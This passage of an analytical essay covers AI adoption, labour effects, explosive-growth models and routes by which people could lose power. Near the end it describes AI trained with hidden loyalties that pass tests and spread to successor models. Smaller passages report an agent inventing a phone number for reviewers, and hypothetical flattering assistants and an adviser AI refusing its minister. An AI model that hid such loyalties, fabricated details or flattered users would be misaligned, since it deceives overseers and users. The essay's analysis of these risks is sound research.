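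A client also has to check which of the AI's results are good. Suppose that checking a result takes a tenth of the work of doing the project (an invented figure), and that a person redoes every failure from scratch. Count the work of doing one project without AI as one unit. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, 100 projects take 10 units of checking and 97.5 of redoing, which is more work than not using AI at all. At 41.3 per cent they take about 69 units, a saving of nearly a third. AI can therefore improve for years before it is worth using, and then become worthwhile quite suddenly. This means a long delay before the first effects is weak evidence that later effects will be slow.

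The labour market shows little disruption so far. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs overall and hiring stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Between May 2023 and October 2026, companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is a small number compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers usually lay off each month. The count is only a rough guide, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway, and it doesn't capture the effect of companies that simply stop hiring. Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would predict, which could hide losses elsewhere while the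 building boom lasts.

Call centres are a better place to look for an effect, since chatbots do much the same work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. A fall of about 5 per cent in nearly three years, in one of the occupations most exposed to AI, looks like ordinary technological change.

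Radiology shows the risk of inferring job losses from AI capability. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Narayanan points out that the profession is still projected to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a capability that explains this growth.

How fast the later stages will go is still uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that the lack of aggregate effects is consistent with slow integration, but also with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on reorganising and benefit later. The pace also differs by sector. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants spread widely among developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration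 and training.

### Utah's prescriptions

Utah is trying a faster route through medical regulation. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three levels of oversight:

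- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

At the first level, the AI saves little of the physician's attention, and the service can't move faster than the physician. At the second level, patients no longer wait for a human decision, but the amount of human work still grows with every prescription. The service can expand without a matching increase in doctors only at the third level. The pilot moves from the human approval that Kapoor and Narayanan consider impractical at scale to the auditing they recommend.

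A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* cases pass without a serious error, the true error rate is below 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred clean cases therefore support a rate below 3 per cent, and 500 support one below 0.6 per cent. That may be enough for acne cream, but for a drug with which a mistake could kill, a regulator might want evidence of fewer than one serious error in 10,000 cases, which takes about 30,000 clean cases. At 20 patients a day, the acne pilot would reach 500 patients in 25 days, while a pilot for the riskier drug would need about four years to reach 30,000.

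Safety requirements do slow adoption, but how much depends on the stakes and on how many patients the regulator lets the system treat. A regulator can shorten the wait by letting the AI practise under supervision, but may never get proof of safety if it demands that proof before any use. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Other states can refuse to follow, which makes this a decision point in the sense used in "AI as Normal Technology".

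### Objections and the authors' replies

The fastest path to superintelligence involves hardly any of these institutions. *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, contrasts AI 2027, where progress happens inside one company, with the normal-technology account, which describes rough feedback between research and everyday use. An AI company can adopt its own models without waiting for customers or a medical regulator. Its staff know the tools, and the work is largely digital. The speed-up of research at Anthropic suggests that this kind of adoption is already well advanced.

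In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI improving itself would not produce superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. They also thought the field was far from such self-improvement. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself.

Narayanan (2026) has since made this concession part of his main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told a machine learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He urged his audience to take that possibility seriously, but argued that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. On 10 November, the day the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The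 missing quadrant in responses to AI*, launched a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects for self-improvement. They still expect the pace of transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI capabilities.

This reply works better for jobs than for safety. A superhuman researcher in a data centre would not by itself reorganise the world's hospitals, but it could do harm before they had reorganised. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this point, agreeing that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) whether AI was really normal. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals,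 schools and power grids than restrict what AI companies may release, because models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. But if restrictions gain only a few months, those defences have to improve quickly, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the US government as bad at this kind of work.

Another objection is that AI could do the work of adoption. Sarma and colleagues, in setting out the case for rapid diffusion, report the argument that a sufficiently capable system might learn a firm's unwritten habits, redesign its procedures and train its staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) suggests paying people to let a developer record them doing tasks that nobody has written down, then training AI on the recordings.

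An experiment by the sceptics themselves gives this some support. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote the app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and passed Apple's review. It forgot where the correct login details were stored and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and one of these errors needed human help. Building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had responded. The agent did the paperwork and then had to wait for Apple's decision. Better AI could likewise fill in a hospital's application for approval, but it couldn't grant the approval unless people let it.

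A third complaint is about the comparison with earlier technologies such as electric motors, which did not design better versions of themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This limited point is sound, because both sides predict a slow start, so observing one would not show which side is right. According to theahura, the only remaining dispute is whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, displaced workers will have no new tasks to move to.

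Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the proper comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They admit that in chess the human partner no longer adds anything, but think few important tasks are like chess. For example, they expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they could be proved wrong long before the economy is transformed. AI has recently done better than experts at choosing AI experiments, which suggests that there may be at least one other important task where people will soon add nothing to what AI can do alone.

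### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 people from both sides published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI works mostly as a normal, tool-like technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They expected existing benchmarks to be largely exhausted by 2028, but thought that through at least 2029 AI would still fail at some routine tasks and be unfit for settings that demand very high reliability. They also expected AI's economic impact to be comparable to the internet's.

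A year later, models have largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025, sooner than expected. So far they also still fail at some routine tasks, as expected. On *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions that are easy for people, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions. The warning that high scores do not mean automation of real work is still correct, but the rise in the Remote Labor Index makes it less reassuring than it was. Employment figures do not yet show an economic effect on the scale of the internet.

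The larger change is that the AI 2027 authors now think AI may well match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If that happens, the condition the shared forecast depends on will stop holding before most of the forecast's dates arrive.

Such changes are less likely to affect the agreement on policy. Both camps wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, to require transparency and independent audits, and to prevent recursive self-improvement without outside monitoring. METR's assessment of Anthropic was an early example of such monitoring, though it depended on the company's consent.

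## Economic models of explosive growth and its limits

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics, cars and computers have all arrived since then, and none of them changed the long-run rate. Some growth economists still think AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster, because it might replace workers altogether, whereas earlier machines took over only some of their tasks. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with roughly 23 years at the recent rate of about 3 per cent.

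### How growth could feed on itself

Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Davidson's explanation is that more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they got richer. Since then, higher output has led to more machines but not more people. AI that could do people's work would restore the loop, because higher output could pay for more AI.

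Economists write the research part of this loop as an equation. If *A* is the stock of useful ideas and *S* is the number of researchers, then

d*A*/d*t* = *S* × *A*^φ

The left side is the rate at which new ideas arrive, and φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for more. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *S* × *A*^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, growth slows as ideas accumulate, unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

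Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, ask what happens when machines do all the research. The stock of machines, *K*, takes the place of the researchers:

d*A*/d*t* = *K* × *A*^φ

Now the growth rate can rise, because better ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If *K* grows in step with *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^φ. With φ at 0.5 and initial growth of 2 per cent a year, growth reaches 4 per cent after 50 years, when the stock of ideas has quadrupled, and 20 per cent after 90. The formula gives infinity after 100 years, so in practice some limit missing from the equation would slow growth before then. If machines make all the goods but people still do the research, growth rates keep rising but stay finite at every date.

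With φ at zero or below, the research loop does not explode, and there is good evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. But in this example people still make the goods. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models machines doing both the research and the production. It assumes that twice as many machines could make about twice as many goods, and uses an estimate from US data which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. Doubling both the machines and the research effort therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling comes sooner, although the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows the process.

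Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument requires no new ideas. They estimate that enough hardware and electricity to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker in 2023. If software could use that hardware as well as a brain does, an economy that invested 20 per cent of its output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year just by adding AI workers. But the calculation leaves out robots, and they mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the same formula would require the economy to invest 83 per cent of its output. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for physical work such as plumbing, at least until robots get much cheaper.

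Davidson finds explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average up to 2100, although the survey gave them no information about advanced AI.

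Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), simulates the whole loop in which investment buys compute and better algorithms, these let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. A hypothetical planner sets investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Users choose how much compute full automation needs and how much the tasks still done by humans slow production, so the model gives a range of possible trajectories rather than a single forecast. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is very little evidence for many of these settings. The model ignores what AI could do for research in other fields, which makes its growth projections too low. It also treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, which pushes the projections up because robots have progressed more slowly than chatbots.

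### Weak links

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Charles Jones attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that still need a person and so limit output. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

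How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between the tasks that make up the economy. When this elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and a fixed amount of any one task limits total output even if the amounts of all the others are unlimited.

Suppose the economy consists of ten equally important tasks. AI does nine of them without limit, and the tenth stays exactly as it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, this is Amdahl's law again, and output rises at most tenfold. In general, if a share *r* of the economy stays unchanged and the elasticity is σ, the most that output can rise is

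(1/*r*)^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of one third the exponent is a half, so the limit is the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

But it is odd to assume that the tenth task stays unchanged when nine tenths of the economy's workers and equipment are now idle. Erdil and Besiroglu assume they all move to the tenth task, which then gets ten times the input.

| Elasticity | Most that output can rise if the last tenth stays unchanged | If everything moves to the last tenth |
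|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 1/3 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The truth is probably between the two columns. Displaced accountants can learn to care for the elderly, but retraining takes time and some will not do the work well.

The first column's assumption leads to some small estimates. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3 and find that unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1 per cent, because software is only about 2 per cent of the economy. Automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports that Jones gets 19 per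 cent even when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that answer at an elasticity of 0.2, but at 0.5 output would double.

The 19 per cent gain would rise to about 140 per cent if all the people and equipment released by automating half the economy moved to the other half. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a fair estimate of what free cognitive work would add before anyone changed jobs, but a poor estimate of the total gain.

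The limit would disappear only if machines did every essential task, including physical work and looking after people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If people always had to do 5 per cent of tasks, automating the rest without limit would raise output 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, again assuming that no workers switch tasks. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti assume this is 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the usual American growth rate.

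Governments could also create a weak link by requiring a human judge or doctor. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because many countries would have to keep such rules for decades while giving up enormous gains. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out. This is a good reason to doubt that one country can stop a technology from spreading, but it is weaker evidence of whether voters at home would let a machine act as a judge.

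### Robots, energy and clinical trials

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the idea of an essential task to physical work. Moravec's paradox is that some tasks people find easy, such as picking up an unfamiliar object, are hard for machines. If compute is limited, people can keep a physical job because automating it costs too much. If compute is unlimited, human labour stays necessary only if machines cannot do some essential physical task at any price. This is a much stronger condition, and nobody has identified a task that clearly meets it.

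Energy is a different kind of limit because power stations already need very few workers. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. The laws of thermodynamics cap the share of heat that a plant can turn into electricity, and superintelligence would not change them. But an economy can build more plants, so the speed of construction limits growth. *GATE* represents this limit for computing hardware by making rapid expansion disproportionately expensive. For example, a chip factory costs more to build in one year than in three.

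Some processes take time no matter how much anyone spends. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The drug entered Phase 3, the large final test before approval, in September 2026. Insilico estimated in its announcement that approval may be three to four years away if things go well. Better AI might have found the drug sooner, but observing its effects on patients' lungs over a year would still take a year.

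This kind of delay postpones each drug but does not necessarily reduce the number that reach patients. If AI produces ten times as many good candidates and companies test them side by side, ten times as many drugs reach patients four years later, provided there are enough clinics and volunteers. Delays slow progress more when each step depends on the result of the last. If every round of a technology's development takes four years and at best doubles its performance, it cannot improve by more than 19 per cent a year on average, regardless of how capable the researchers are. AI could help by making each round achieve more, for example by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail.

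Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in putting investment to use only slightly reduce the economy-wide growth they predict. The time clinical trials take is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a medical revolution by 2028 than to doubt explosive growth by 2050.

### The falling cost of cognitive work

The cost of cognitive work, by contrast, may soon stop being much of a constraint. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that better hardware cuts the cost of a fixed AI job by a factor of 1.5 a year and better algorithms cut it by a factor of 3, which the report rounds down to a combined factor of 4. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Customer prices for a fixed level of performance have recently fallen even faster, by a factor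 of 5 to 13 a year.

A millionfold fall in the cost of the tasks AI can do could raise total output by only about half. Suppose that these tasks make up a third of the economy, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. If the economy gets four times as much of this work in the first year, output rises by 33 per cent. Another fourfold increase the next year adds about 9 per cent, and a third adds about 2 per cent. All later years combined add less than 1 per cent, because by then the other two thirds of the economy limits output.

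Cheap cognitive work would matter much more if it helped machines take over new tasks. A company that can afford a million times as much engineering work might design robots that were previously too expensive to develop. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. They also say costs may fall less than they project, because most useful work might require ever larger models and because competitors, such as attackers and defenders in cyber-defence, might respond to lower prices by using far more compute.

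### The speed at which the last human tasks disappear

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth changes as machines take over more of both production and research. In one simulation, automation follows its historical pattern. Growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is close to 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential task always requires people. The paper is a draft, and its numbers are already changing. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the second simulation reaches 13 per cent.

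Both simulations use the same elasticity, which determines how much each remaining human task holds back the economy. Their results are far apart because they assume different automation rates, meaning the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. This rate starts at about 1.7 per cent in the slow case and 4 per cent in the fast one. It determines how long the remaining tasks hold back the economy, and the disagreement about explosive growth is mostly about this rate.

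Critics of Jones dispute the same number. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent. It objects that Jones extends a century-long trend in which the last tasks are always slow to automate, whereas AI that is general enough might learn those tasks about as easily as the earlier ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

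Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1 per cent in fifteen years, machines would have to take over about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical rate. A cheap general-purpose robot might make this possible, but software alone probably would not.

The historical rate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti got it by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, year by year. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this estimate falls to 0.1 if the true historical rate was half what they measured.

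Better data on tasks would therefore be more useful than another growth model. Statisticians could follow a fixed list of manual tasks, such as rewiring houses or lifting patients, and record each year what share machines do without help and how the hourly cost of robot work compares with a human wage.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks can be estimated from changes in prices and spending. If a fixed set of cognitive tasks becomes four times cheaper and the elasticity is 0.5, their share of national spending should fall by about half. If the elasticity is above 1, their share should rise. The set of tasks has to stay the same, because AI that takes over new tasks will attract more spending even as each task gets cheaper. Existing estimates mostly compare capital with labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but that includes firms replacing workers with machines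 on the same task, so it is little help in estimating how well one task can substitute for another. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* adds that even a good figure for the whole economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists, since the average can be high even if nothing can replace one essential task.

Growth statistics would be a poor early warning of full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, the economy grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years whether or not it eventually automates everything.

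## How people could lose power when their labour is no longer needed

An economy that ran without workers could be very rich, but the growth models don't cover who would decide how to use the wealth. Ordinary people have a say today partly because others depend on them. Firms need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers who obey. If AI could replace these people, those in power would have less reason to keep everyone else content.

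Two works build different paths on this premise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of influence that nobody plans. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, neither path requires AI systems to take power for themselves.

### How much leverage comes from being needed

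Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the premise into a bargaining model. People and AI divide a stock of resources. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, it leaves people only as much as it gains from their cooperation. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people, and *x* the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. Trade can leave people better off than before only if

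*x* < 1 − θ

If keeping the human workforce and its institutions running takes a larger share, the same condition applies to that share. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them. People can stay ahead until the AI alone can produce 90 per cent of what it produces with them. The AI's overall capability does not affect this condition, because it raises output with and without people in the same proportion.

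People also have leverage if they can cause damage, for instance by shutting down data centres. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its potential output as a result, the limit on *x* rises to 1 − θ + γ. But a fixed amount of damage matters less as output grows. Damage worth 20 per cent of output would be worth only 2 per cent after a tenfold expansion, which would be too little to protect people's tenth of the resources once θ reached 1.

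People can also lack leverage even if AI needs them as a group. Mohseni shows that if the AI can get the same work from several competing groups, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. Only those who control something that nobody else can supply, such as the most advanced chips, keep real leverage. A small group could therefore benefit greatly from AI's remaining dependence on people, while everyone else relied on that group's goodwill.

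The model assumes, without proof, that θ will approach 1. The weak links Jones describes could delay this for a long time. The people who did the last essential tasks would together have great leverage, but they would probably need a union or a licensing system to use it.

### Replacement in the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues think that people keep large institutions working in their interest in two ways, and that replacing people with AI weakens both. People have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do the work, so an institution that treats them too badly stops functioning.

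A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so an owner who would rather keep staff may be unable to afford to. As wages shrink, households buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and firms have less reason to care what households want. Managers also hand over decisions about hiring, buying and investing to AI, because a firm that waits for a person to decide is slower than its rivals.

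Until now, people have written and spread nearly all of a culture's songs, news and arguments. There has also been a limit on how harmful a popular idea could become, because a society whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would fall behind its neighbours. If AI did the work, a society could keep beliefs that were terrible for the people in it. AI companions might also become many people's main source of conversation and advice.

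The state needs people to pay taxes, run its administration and use force. Officials can refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace the officials and soldiers, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, few people might understand them well enough to object.

A change in the economy, culture or government puts pressure on the other two. Rich firms can pay for lobbying and media. New beliefs, such as that AI systems deserve to own property, affect which laws voters will accept. Laws that favour automation speed up the replacement of workers. Societies normally use one institution to correct another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but that is much harder if both institutions are changing in the same direction.

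People could lose influence through thousands of decisions to use AI, most of which seem sensible to whoever makes them. An insurer uses it to cut costs, a tax office to collect more revenue, and a media company to hold people's attention. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, since each of these systems does what its owner asked.

### From automated firms to political influence

In a hypothetical country, wages make up 60 per cent of national income, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. Firms then replace most of their staff with AI, and national income doubles while wages fall by two-thirds.

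| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 36 |
| Total tax | 26 | 42 |

The government is now about 60 per cent richer, and wages supply a seventh of its revenue instead of more than two-thirds. Before automation, a general strike would have stopped most profits as well as wages, because firms could not operate without staff. Now a strike would cost the treasury very little. The AI companies have gained the leverage that workers lost, because they can threaten to move their data centres abroad.

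Suppose a minister has to choose between a retraining programme and cheap electricity for data centres, and the data centres would bring in more tax. Workers can still vote her out, but her opponents need money for their campaigns, and the companies that run the data centres have most of it. If those companies also persuade her to drop rules that require human staff, more firms automate and the next government depends on workers even less.

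Something similar has happened in countries that depend on oil revenue. Governments that get their money from natural resources instead of taxpayers often become less accountable, which Davidson and colleagues call the "resource curse". But Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which is a reason to settle who will benefit from AI revenue before most of it arrives. The government in the example can easily afford to support everyone who has lost a job, but it has lost some of its reason to do so.

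### Ownership, votes and AI advisers

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that everyone would lose power in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that the profits of an automated economy have to go to someone. If AI systems own nothing and earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own the machines, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, adds that such a tax might distort behaviour less than a tax on people, because AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure.

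Most people, however, own too little to live on, so they would need the government to tax the owners and share out the money. Owners would also depend on the government to enforce their property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but in a fully automated economy almost everyone would be like a pensioner who may go hungry if he loses his pension.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote Gradual Disempowerment, raised the related worry that a small number of people might legally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's while neither producing anything nor making any decisions. He compared them to kings who became figureheads, and thought it unclear whether anyone would go on respecting their property. He also accepted that people might be so cheap to keep alive that they would be fine. Mohseni replies that being cheap to keep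 alive doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. An AI that is indifferent to people still loses whatever resources it leaves them, so somebody has to enforce their rights, and if another AI does that, it has to care about people.

The comparison with kings supports the argument less than it seems to, because people who are losing power tend to notice and fight. Charles I fought a civil war, lost and was executed. James II was deposed, and later English monarchs gave up power knowing that the same could happen to them.

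For other kinds of disempowerment, *How to Count AIs* relies on politics, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer for the early years, when voters who see jobs disappearing can demand taxes on AI or reserve certain jobs for people. It is weaker later, because an election changes policy only if officials, courts and police carry out the result, and by then AI systems under someone else's control may be doing much of that work.

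Davidson's objection about advisers is harder to answer. If developers know how to align AI, the leaders of governments and AI companies can have truthful assistants that warn them before they lose control. There are only a few dozen such leaders, so they should be able to agree to stop in time. He also expects millions of AI systems to be working on alignment during the slow decline, so moderately misaligned AI might not last long enough to cause it.

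One reply is that an AI adviser may serve the institution instead of the person it advises. A ministry's AI might refuse to help a minister who wanted to dismantle the ministry. Leaders may also understand the warning and still accept an arrangement that keeps them rich and powerful for life. Davidson describes a scenario, which he found more convincing than he expected, where about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers. In it, most people choose assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and those who want the truth are a shrinking minority.

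He still guesses that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The number is only a guess, but he seems right about who would lose power. Gradual Disempowerment explains well why a government might neglect citizens who have no work or taxes to offer. It is less convincing on why the people who run that government would also lose power, unless their AI was misaligned.

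He also objects to treating every handover as a loss, since aligned AI might decide better than people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to change the rules. It treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A city that lets AI run its buses has lost little if the council can still change the routes or cancel the contract.

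### Political backlash

The story so far has a surprisingly passive public. In August 2026, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised Gradual Disempowerment and similar accounts for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He lists several social mechanisms that could instead split the path into branches:

- Interpretation: people respond to what they think AI is doing. If the public blames AI for layoffs, it may turn against AI even where bad management was the real cause.
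- Mobilisation: workers who lose their jobs or autonomy may organise against AI, while people whose living depends on AI companies organise to defend it.
- Path dependence: early choices, such as whether to let anyone download a model, shape what comes later and are hard to undo.
- National differences: the EU, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results.
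- Reactance: people who feel that something threatens their freedom try to win it back, although others may become attached to AI companions and want more of them.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which expectations about AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before very powerful AI exists. A widely believed forecast of human disempowerment might prevent the outcome it predicts.

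Jedlička makes a good case that one smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely, but his case that resistance would succeed is weaker. His historical examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and he admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, but they won because the studios still needed writers. A strike would put little pressure on anyone if the strikers' work were no longer needed.

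The timing of a backlash matters because an early one could change tax law, labour law and the rules for government use of AI, while a late one might face an automated police force, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to make revolt harder. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. This is the least reassuring version of his argument, because people might wait until they had already lost most of their leverage.

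### Seizing power with AI

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, largely because a plotter has to persuade soldiers to take part. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection. They are referring to systems far more capable than those of April 2025, able to outperform top experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They identify three risk factors, each with its own technical and institutional requirements.

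| Risk factor | Technical requirement | Institutional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | AI and robots that can replace officials or soldiers | A leader with enough authority to deploy them and put personal orders above the law |
| Hidden loyalty | A loyalty that passes tests and survives later training | Weak oversight of developers, and an army or government that relies on their systems |
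| Exclusive access | AI far more capable than anyone else's | A dominant company or state project in which few people can use the best models |

An AI workforce can become loyal to one person without anybody planning a coup. Suppose an army rushing to deploy robots trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but does not specify which comes first. The gap could go unnoticed until a head of state gives an illegal order. Human staff can check a leader by refusing orders. During the Watergate scandal in 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. After a coup, a leader with an AI workforce could also ignore strikes and replace the people who had helped.

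An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Researchers had already trained models to conceal their aims, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to train a prominent model this way without anyone noticing. It would get easier if AI took over AI development, because a chief executive could tell AI systems to build in a hidden loyalty, and few employees would be in a position to notice. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to the models they built, including models for the army.

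Testing might catch this, depending on what the testers can examine. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had planted. Teams with access to the training data found it, and a team that could only question the model did not.

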